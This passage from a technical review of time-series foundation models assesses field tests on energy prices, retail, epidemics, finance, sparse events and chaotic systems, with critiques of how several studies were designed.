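| TimesFM-2.5 | 16.76 | 11.53 | 0.97 |
| Repeat the latest full day of prices | 23.57 | 14.11 | 1.27 |

Every TSFM had a much lower error than a forecast that repeated old prices. However, the 80% ranges of the two t0 models contained only 74% to 75% of actual prices. Plots of selected days show that t0-beta's range covered some peaks but missed the extreme ones, even though the input included outages and weather. The comparison did not include a specialised price model.

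Accuracy and profit were only loosely related. A forecast that repeated old prices had a 70% higher error than Chronos-2 but earned almost as much, with a slightly better Sharpe ratio. Macrocosm picked the best of five trading rules for each model after seeing the results, which inflates every model's results. Always betting that real-time prices would be lower earned $11.82 million without any forecast, more than TiRex-2 or TimesFM-2.5 did.

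Lipiecki and Weron found a similar mismatch between accuracy and profit when they simulated using a battery to trade electricity, buying in cheap hours and selling in expensive ones. TabPFN earned the most under the riskier strategies, but the specialised neural network earned more when the trader accepted less risk, even though its forecasts were less accurate on average.

### Retail sales

Chronos-2's retail examples, which include promotions and a store closure, are illustrations rather than measurements of accuracy. One of the invented promotion schedules gives some evidence of how the model handles unfamiliar conditions. It had a promotion every day, which the shop had never tried, and Chronos-2 forecast high sales with a considerably wider range. That response is sensible, but there is no record of what sales would have been under that schedule.

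In the main measurements, t0-alpha's loss fell by 43% on daily Rossmann sales but barely changed on weekly and monthly M5 sales. The time scale partly explains the difference. If a shop that opens six days a week closes for a public holiday, a forecast that ignores the holiday is completely wrong for that day, but the weekly total is off by only a sixth and the monthly total by about 4%. The effects of separate promotions are also harder to distinguish in longer totals.

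Meyer and colleagues supplied Rossmann's opening days together with its promotions and holidays, so much of the 43% gain may come from knowing when shops are closed. The gain could be much smaller for a retailer that already sets its forecast to zero on closed days.

The M5 result has a different weakness, because t0-alpha's developers listed M5, but not Rossmann, among the datasets that overlap with its training data. If the network was trained on the M5 sales, its forecasts without covariates may have been unusually good, leaving less room for improvement from prices and calendar events.

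Neither test included a model fitted to the retailer's data. The Amazon supply-chain study did, but the specialists' factor model matched Chronos-2 only on the main totals. It is still unclear whether a TSFM with a promotion calendar beats well-tuned boosted trees at a typical retailer.

### Illness, consumer prices and tourism

Three further tests by Ansari and colleagues have no covariates. They compare Chronos-2 forecasting each series alone with Chronos-2 forecasting related series together.

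The forecasting targets in the first test were weekly rates of acute respiratory infection and influenza-like illness in 31 European countries. The baseline was the official ensemble of RespiCast, a European forecasting hub that combines models from many teams, including models of how infections spread. The test used the data as they stood on each forecast date, without the revisions that health agencies often make to recent counts.

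Chronos-2 was about as accurate as the ensemble at one week ahead, even when it forecast each country alone. It was significantly more accurate at longer horizons, and forecasting the countries together improved its accuracy further. Waves of infection often reach some countries before others, so neighbouring series may act as leading indicators. The test covers 67 forecast dates between October 2024 and January 2026, little more than one full winter season, so the ranking could change with a different virus or an unusual season.

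The second test used monthly German consumer prices for 110 groups of products from 2021 to 2025. When Chronos-2 forecast each group alone, it did about as well as ARIMA and exponential smoothing. When it forecast related groups together, such as all kinds of food, it did significantly better than both at horizons of 3 and 12 months. The statistical test overstates the certainty of this result because the results for the 110 groups are not independent. Ansari and colleagues made one set of forecasts per year, and the inflation of 2021 to 2023 raised most prices together.

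The third test used Australian tourism figures, which form a hierarchy in which cities add up to states and states to the national total. When Chronos-2 forecast each series separately, its forecast for a total differed from the sum of its parts by 15.2% on average in the monthly data. Forecasting all 555 series together reduced this to 4.4%, although nothing in the input described the hierarchy. After the team replaced each total with the sum of its parts, the joint forecasts were also more accurate than those of a neural network trained for this kind of data.

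These gains are larger than the 1% that Chronos-2 got from extra targets on fev-bench. Short histories may explain the difference. The quarterly tourism series have only 36 observations each, which leaves more information for related series to add. Ansari and colleagues also chose these cases themselves, whereas fev-bench has a fixed list.

### Shares and interest rates

*Multivariate Financial Forecasting using the Chronos Time Series Foundation Models* (Das, Goyal and Yadav, 2026) reports that Chronos-2 forecast financial series more accurately together than separately. The study covered seven large technology shares and ten US Treasury interest rates, forecasting each group one and three months ahead. Joint forecasting within each group reduced the average percentage error on shares from 8.4% to 7.1%, and the root mean squared error on interest rates from 0.187 to 0.042 percentage points.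 These gains are surprising because traders quickly act on any useful signal in one price about another, which should make cross-series forecasting hard in financial markets.

The interest-rate result is hard to believe. If a rate follows a random walk with a daily standard deviation of s, the typical error is about 3.3s for a one-month forecast and 5.7s for a three-month one. The separate forecasts of the ten-year rate had an error of 0.218, which implies a daily movement of about 0.05 percentage points. The joint forecasts had an error of only 0.034, so they would have to be more accurate over one to three months than a random-walk forecast is for the next day.

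The pattern across maturities suggests an explanation:

| Treasury rate | Error, forecast separately | Error, forecast jointly |
|---|---|---|
| 3-month | 0.123 | 0.062 |
| 2-year | 0.185 | 0.041 |
| 10-year | 0.218 | 0.034 |
| 30-year | 0.201 | 0.044 |

When the rates are forecast jointly, those in the middle of the range, which have close neighbours on both sides, have the smallest errors. The same pattern would appear if Chronos-2 had received the future values of the other rates and estimated the missing one from its neighbours. Das and colleagues do not say whether they withheld those values. They argue against leakage through the pretraining data, but that is a separate problem. Until someone checks their public code for whether the future values were withheld, the study is poor evidence that related series help to forecast markets.

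Forecasting shares and interest rates together gave no overall improvement over forecasting each group separately. This result makes sense even if future values leaked, since the neighbouring rates would already supply nearly all the information needed.

### A small model for one household

Karaouli, Coquenet and colleagues (2025) argue in *How Foundational are Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting?* that small dedicated networks can match much larger pretrained ones. They used two years of daily electricity use from one home, without covariates. They trained SAMFormer, a network with fewer than 50,000 parameters, from scratch and fine-tuned a version of TimesFM with about 500 million. In forecasts of 128 days from the previous 128, SAMFormer's mean absolute error was 4.28 and TimesFM's was 4.49.

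The difference is 5%, and the dataset is too small to support a general claim. Each example spans 256 days, so two years of data contain fewer than three non-overlapping examples, even before any are set aside for training. SAMFormer's error varied by only 0.05 between training runs, but that measures the effect of random starting weights, not how the result would change for another home.

The paper's zero-shot results also weaken the argument. At the same history length and horizon, TiRex had an error of 3.78 without training on the home's data. If both experiments used the same test days, the best forecast came from a pretrained model, and the comparison mainly shows that TimesFM was the wrong model to fine-tune.

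## Results on sparse events, regime changes and chaotic series

Most field tests measure average error on series with strong daily or yearly cycles, so a model can do well on them while missing everything unusual. A few studies focus on series whose important features don't follow the calendar, such as occasional sales, trend reversals and chaotic motion. Nearly all of these studies give the model only the target's history, so they mainly measure how much a TSFM can extract from that history without covariates.

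### Predicting which days will have a sale

Some decisions depend on whether an event happens, not its size. For example, a repair visit costs about the same however large the fault is. Schoess and von Wangenheim therefore used 12 TSFMs to rank the next 64 steps of a sparse series by how likely each was to contain an event. The input was a year of daily values or two weeks of hourly values, with no covariates. The five datasets cover individual customers' purchases on Amazon, item sales from Favorita and M5, taxi pickups in New York, and visits to Wikipedia pages.

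The main score is average precision. Days are ranked from most to least likely to have an event. For each day that had one, the score takes the share of days ranked at or above it that also had one, then averages those shares. If two days out of four have sales and the model ranks them first and third, the average precision is (1/1 + 2/3)/2, or 0.833. A random ranking would average 0.681, so the researchers rescale the score to (0.833 − 0.681)/(1 − 0.681), or 0.48. On this scale, 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

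They compared the models with a simple reference that needs no training, such as the past frequency of events at each point in the seasonal cycle. No TSFM's point forecast beat this reference by more than 0.031 on any dataset. On a second measure, which weights the whole ranking equally instead of favouring the top, the median TSFM did worse than the reference on all five datasets.

Median forecasts that stay near zero partly explain the small gains. Outside the Amazon data, the seven models that forecast the median predicted values near zero at all 64 steps in 11% to 54% of the test windows, although every window contained an event. The other five models rarely forecast near zero but gained just as little, so the median can't be the whole explanation.

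Averaging the quantiles instead of taking the median raised the best gain over the reference from 0.031 to 0.057. Users can do this without extra model computation, because the models already calculate the quantiles.

### Information that the forecast leaves out

Schoess and von Wangenheim then tested whether the networks contain more information about events than their forecasts do. They froze six of the TSFMs, extracted the internal vectors used to produce each forecast, and trained a linear probe, a logistic regression that turns these vectors into a score for each of the 64 steps. Training the probe requires labels that mark which steps had events in a separate set of training data.

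The probe ranked events better than the same network's forecast did in 29 of 30 network-dataset pairs. The table shows gains over the simple reference.

| Dataset | Share of zeros | Reference score | Best TSFM forecast | Best probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon purchases | 88% | 0.008 | +0.002 | +0.006 |
| Favorita sales | 46% | 0.103 | +0.023 | +0.092 |
| M5 sales | 64% | 0.043 | +0.013 | +0.033 |
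| New York taxis | 74% | 0.185 | +0.031 | +0.049 |
| Wikipedia visits | 66% | 0.015 | +0.006 | +0.057 |

This comparison favours the probe, which was trained on labelled examples of the task, while the forecast used none. To see what pretraining adds, the researchers replaced each network's weights with random ones and trained the probe again. Even a random network turns the history into many mixed features, and a regression can pick out the useful ones. Probes on random networks beat the pretrained network's own forecast in 15 of the 30 cases, so the labels account for much of the improvement. Probes on pretrained networks still beat those on random networks in 26 cases, and all four exceptions came from one model, Timer.

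The best evidence that information is lost in forecasts comes from training the same kind of regression, with labels, on each model's internal vectors and on its outputs. The regressions on internal vectors did better on the Favorita, M5 and Wikipedia data, so some information about events was lost between those vectors and the output. Bai found similar losses for trends, cycles and the effects of covariates, as did Yang and colleagues.

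A user with event labels may not need a TSFM. Gradient-boosted trees trained on the raw history came within 0.012 of the best probe on Amazon, M5 and taxi data, and were slightly ahead of it on Favorita. On the Wikipedia data, they led the median probe by 0.115. However, 68% of the zeros in that data are missing records, so the trees may have partly learned to predict gaps. On windows without missing values, their lead shrank to 0.039.

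### Trends that reverse

Jander, van Heeswijk and Mes (2026), in *Causal Analysis for Time Series Foundation Models*, changed one property of a synthetic series at a time and checked whether the forecast changed with it. In their regime-switching test, the series alternates between rising and falling by about 1 per step, switching direction after a fixed number of steps. Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5 received 200 steps and forecast the next 200, with 50 versions of the noise for each setting.

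Chronos-2 continued the pattern when the series reversed every 5, 10 or 25 steps, but failed when it reversed every 50 steps or more. TimesFM-2.5 failed at intervals of 25 steps or more. Jander and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the length of each phase or the small number of visible reversals caused the failures. A history with a reversal every 50 steps contains only three reversals.

In another of their tests, both models preserved the wavelength of a noisy sine wave up to 100 steps, the longest tested. A series that reverses every 50 steps also repeats every 100, so both histories contain two full cycles, and the small number of repetitions alone does not explain the failure. The sharp corners may matter, or the models may have seen few such shapes in training. Jander and colleagues favour the second explanation, pointing out that 11 of the 23 datasets used to train Chronos-2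 come from energy and transport, where smooth daily cycles are common. They did not test this by retraining, but further training did improve Chronos-2's forecasts of exponential growth.

The reversals in this test come on a fixed schedule, so the history contains everything needed to forecast them. Despite its name, the test therefore has little to do with unexpected regime changes. If the reversals came at random times, a forecast that hedged between rising and falling would be right.

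Jander and colleagues also report that both models overestimate persistence, the tendency of a series to stay near its recent values. They tested series in which each value retains a fraction β of the previous one, and both models produced nearly flat forecasts where the real series was jagged. But a nearly flat forecast is correct here, because with β at 0.3, only 2.7% of a departure from the average remains after three steps, so the best forecast is close to the average. Smooth forecasts are a problem for anyone who needs realistic simulated paths, but the smoothness isn't evidence that the forecasts are inaccurate.

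Another test used a series that builds up to a threshold and then drops to zero. Chronos-2 preserved this pattern better than TimesFM-2.5. However, under the published equations, the series rises by only about 0.24 per step, so it could not reach a threshold of 50 within the 200-step history. The results for thresholds of 50 and above are therefore hard to interpret.

### Supplying the date of a change

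When forecasters know the date of a change in advance, they can give it to the model. Dudley and colleagues tried this with TabPFN, the pretrained model for tables, on infectious-disease data from Thailand between 1980 and 2021. Each example covers 30 time steps around a change in government policy, and an added column gives the distance to the change. The other examples, including some for different diseases, serve as context, so the model can learn without retraining how earlier changes unfolded.

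The error reduction of about 25% came in three-step forecasts made shortly before the change. It faded afterwards, as the change showed up in new data. Every version of the model, including the one without the date, also had a column stating whether the policy was expected to raise or lower cases. The 25% therefore measures how much the date helps when the likely direction is already known. The context could also include examples from years after the one being forecast, which a real forecaster would not have.

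The researchers also tested dates of announcements by the US Federal Reserve. The model forecast the next day's federal funds rate and S&P 500 share index level, although the researchers describe this as forecasting volatility. For both series, mean absolute error was lowest when the model received the number of business days to the nearest announcement. The error was slightly higher with that number encoded as sine and cosine waves, and highest without it.

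Knowing the date of an announcement is of limited help for a point forecast. If an interest rate is equally likely to rise or fall by a quarter of a percentage point, the best point forecast is still no change. The date should help more with the forecast range, which ought to widen on announcement days, but the study scored only the point forecasts.

### Chaotic series and the copying baseline

Chaotic systems follow rules with no randomness, yet any small error in their starting state grows exponentially. The Lyapunov time is how long an error takes to grow by a factor of e, about 2.7. An error of 0.1% therefore reaches 30% after ln 300, or 5.7, Lyapunov times. These systems are a useful test because they never repeat exactly, but a long history contains much information about what comes next.

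Zhang and Gilpin (2024), in *Zero-shot forecasting of chaotic systems*, tested the original Chronos on 135 simulated systems. It received 512 values of one variable and forecast the next 300, which cover 10 Lyapunov times. The error measure was the symmetric mean absolute percentage error:

sMAPE = 200 × mean of |actual − forecast| ÷ (|actual| + |forecast|)

The error measure runs from 0 to 200. The larger versions of Chronos kept it below 30 for up to about one Lyapunov time, although their training data contained no chaotic systems. Of the networks that the researchers trained on the same 512 values, only N-BEATS did better. Chronos became less accurate when the system's behaviour drifted over time, as one would expect if the model relied on copying from the history.

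In their later work on context parroting, Zhang and Gilpin found that copying alone had a lower sMAPE on the same 135 systems than Chronos, Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM-2.0, Time-MoE, Moirai 2.0 and DynaMix, a recurrent network pretrained on chaotic systems. It also came closest to the long-run distribution of values and used about a millionth of the computation of Chronos. The next table gives mean absolute errors over 50 steps on four more complex systems.

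| Data | Copying | Chronos | TimesFM-2.0 | Moirai 2.0 | DynaMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated turbulent flow | 0.403 | 0.431 | 0.510 | 0.382 | 0.505 |
| Heart recordings | 0.624 | 0.873 | 0.723 | 0.684 | 0.777 |
| Electronic circuits | 0.083 | 0.111 | 0.196 | 0.213 | 0.425 |
| Simulated coupled oscillators | 0.004 | 0.072 | 0.624 | 0.004 | 0.076 |

The results for turbulence and heart recordings varied so much between test cases that small differences mean little. Among the real measurements, the circuit results are the clearest. Where copying beat the networks, the history contained usable information that the networks missed, so chaos alone can't explain their failure.

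Copying is also limited, because forecasting complex systems accurately would take more history than is realistically available. Its next-step forecast error shrinks in proportion to L^(−1/d), where L is the length of the history and d is the fractal dimension of the system, roughly the number of independent directions in which its state can vary. Halving the error takes 2ᵈ times as much history, which is 4 times for a dimension of 2 and 32 times for a dimension of 5.

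### Pretraining on simulated dynamics

Lai, Bao and Gilpin (2025) changed the training data instead. They started with 129 known chaotic systems, randomly altered their constants, combined them in pairs so that one system drives the other, and kept the results that were still chaotic. This produced about 20,000 training systems. Their model, *Panda*, has 21 million parameters and alternates between attention across time and attention across series.

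On 9,300 new systems, Panda had lower errors over 128 steps than Chronos, TimesFM, Time-MoE and DynaMix. It also beat a version of Chronos fine-tuned on Panda's training data, so the data cannot be the only reason for its lead. Panda's error fell when its training data came from more distinct systems, even though the total amount of data stayed the same.

The 9,300 test systems were generated the same way as the training systems, so recordings of real systems are a harder test. Panda beat the fine-tuned Chronos on recordings of a double pendulum, crawling worms and networks of electronic circuits. Its lead on the circuits grew as the connections between them got stronger. This suggests that cross-series attention helped, since Chronos forecasts each series separately. Removing that attention also made Panda less accurate on simulated systems.

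Panda does less well at long horizons. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the distribution of forecast values is from the true one, and lower values are better.

| Steps forecast | Panda | Fine-tuned Chronos |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 3.93 | 4.72 |
| 2,048 | 5.63 | 5.62 |
| 3,584 | 6.39 | 6.05 |

Panda's forecasts eventually settle towards the average, while Chronos keeps copying oscillations from the history. *Can Transformers predict system collapse in dynamical systems?* (2026) reports the same weakness in a simulated food chain, where Panda followed several cycles accurately but could not reliably detect a later collapse.

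Part of the cause may be training for short-term accuracy. *A Minimal Interpretable Architecture for Zero-Shot Reconstruction of Dynamical Systems* (2026) demonstrates this with DynaBase, a method that adds one adjustable number, α, to copying:

ŷ(t+1) = c(s+1) + α[ŷ(t) − c(s)]

Here c(s) is the past state closest to the current one, and c(s+1) is the state that followed it. When α is 0, the method only copies the past. Any gap between the forecast and the copied stretch shrinks when α is below 1 and grows when α is above 1, as it does in a chaotic system. Choosing α to minimize the squared error one step ahead gave values below 1 on 54 chaotic systems, which removed the chaos from the forecasts. Choosing it to match long-run behaviour instead gave a median of about 1.01.

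### Chaotic and changing systems with a known driver

A covariate can also determine which regime a system is in. *Zero-Shot Long-Term Forecasting in Foundation Models for Non-Autonomous Dynamical Systems* (Hemmer, Plaswig and Durstewitz, 2026) extended DynaBase to use covariates whose future values are known. The method searches the history for a moment when both the target and the covariates were close to their current values. After each step, it replaces its covariate forecasts with the known values.

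The researchers compared it with Chronos-2 and TimesFM-3, using the same covariates and three test windows per dataset. "Mismatch" in the table is a divergence between the distributions of forecast and actual states. MASE here divides by the average step-to-step change during the forecast period, so the figures can't be compared with those from other benchmarks.

| Data and horizon | Measure | DynaBase | Chronos-2 | TimesFM-3 |
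|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical transformer, 200 hours | MASE | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| | Mismatch | 0.4 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| German electricity prices, 5,000 hours | MASE | 2.8 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| | Mismatch | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Human movement, 17 seconds | MASE | 30.2 | 31.6 | 24.4 |
| | Mismatch | 0.2 | 7.2 | 2.4 |

TimesFM-3 did best of the three on electricity prices by both measures. On human movement, it had the lowest error but a much larger mismatch than DynaBase. In a separate test, the researchers supplied labels such as "running" and "jumping" for the coming seconds. DynaBase produced plausible motion, while the body in Chronos-2's forecast got stuck in a single pose.

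They also simulated a system that a control setting switches back and forth between regular cycles and chaos. TimesFM-3 received the future settings but did not reproduce either regime, so supplying the right covariate is not always enough. A forecast that settles at the average can still be the most accurate once the exact path becomes unpredictable. The failure matters most to users who need realistic behaviour, such as the range of motion or the frequency of extremes.

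### Irregularly sampled data

Irregular events are different from irregular sampling, where measurements come at uneven intervals or are missing. *BITS* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested forecasting with irregular sampling on 11 datasets from nine fields. Three zero-shot TSFMs, MIRA, Sundial and Timer, generally did worse than specialised models trained on each dataset, especially when many values were missing. On hospital data from PhysioNet, MIRA's mean squared error was about 19 times that of the best specialised model. MIRA was competitive on four datasets, including one with very uneven sampling but relatively few missing values. The benchmark did not include Chronos-2 or TimesFM-3. *BITS* also warns that a nearly constant forecast can have a low squared error while missing every rise and fall.

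### Remedies and what they require

The remedies for these failures differ in what a user has to supply.

| Requirement | Remedy | What it can fix | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different output | Average the quantiles | Medians of zero that hide differences in risk | Information that never reaches the quantiles |
| Event labels | Train a probe or boosted trees | Information that the forecast discards | Events unlike the labelled ones |
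| A known date | Add the distance to the change | The timing of a scheduled change | Its size, if no similar change has happened before |
| A covariate | Supply the driver's future values | Changes that the driver determines | Responses that the model cannot reproduce |
| Different pretraining | Train on more varied simulated systems | Patterns that are rare in ordinary archives | Drift towards the average at long horizons |

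Averaging quantiles is worth trying first because it needs no new data. Dates and covariates can add information that the history lacks. For example, an "Open" column let Chronos-2 follow a store closure. Labels and different pretraining mainly help a model make better use of the information it already has.

Some forecasting failures, such as missing the day a pipe bursts, would remain whatever data the model received. The date of an unprecedented policy may be known in advance, but its effect is unknown until data arrive. In a chaotic system, measuring the starting state ten times more precisely extends an accurate forecast by only ln 10 (about 2.3) Lyapunov times, and each further extension of that length requires another tenfold improvement.

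On the Amazon purchases, every method performed close to chance, including those trained on event labels. None placed even 0.1 more events among its top eight days than a random ranking would. But the models were given only each customer's purchase history, so other data, such as recent searches or deliveries, might still make some purchases predictable.
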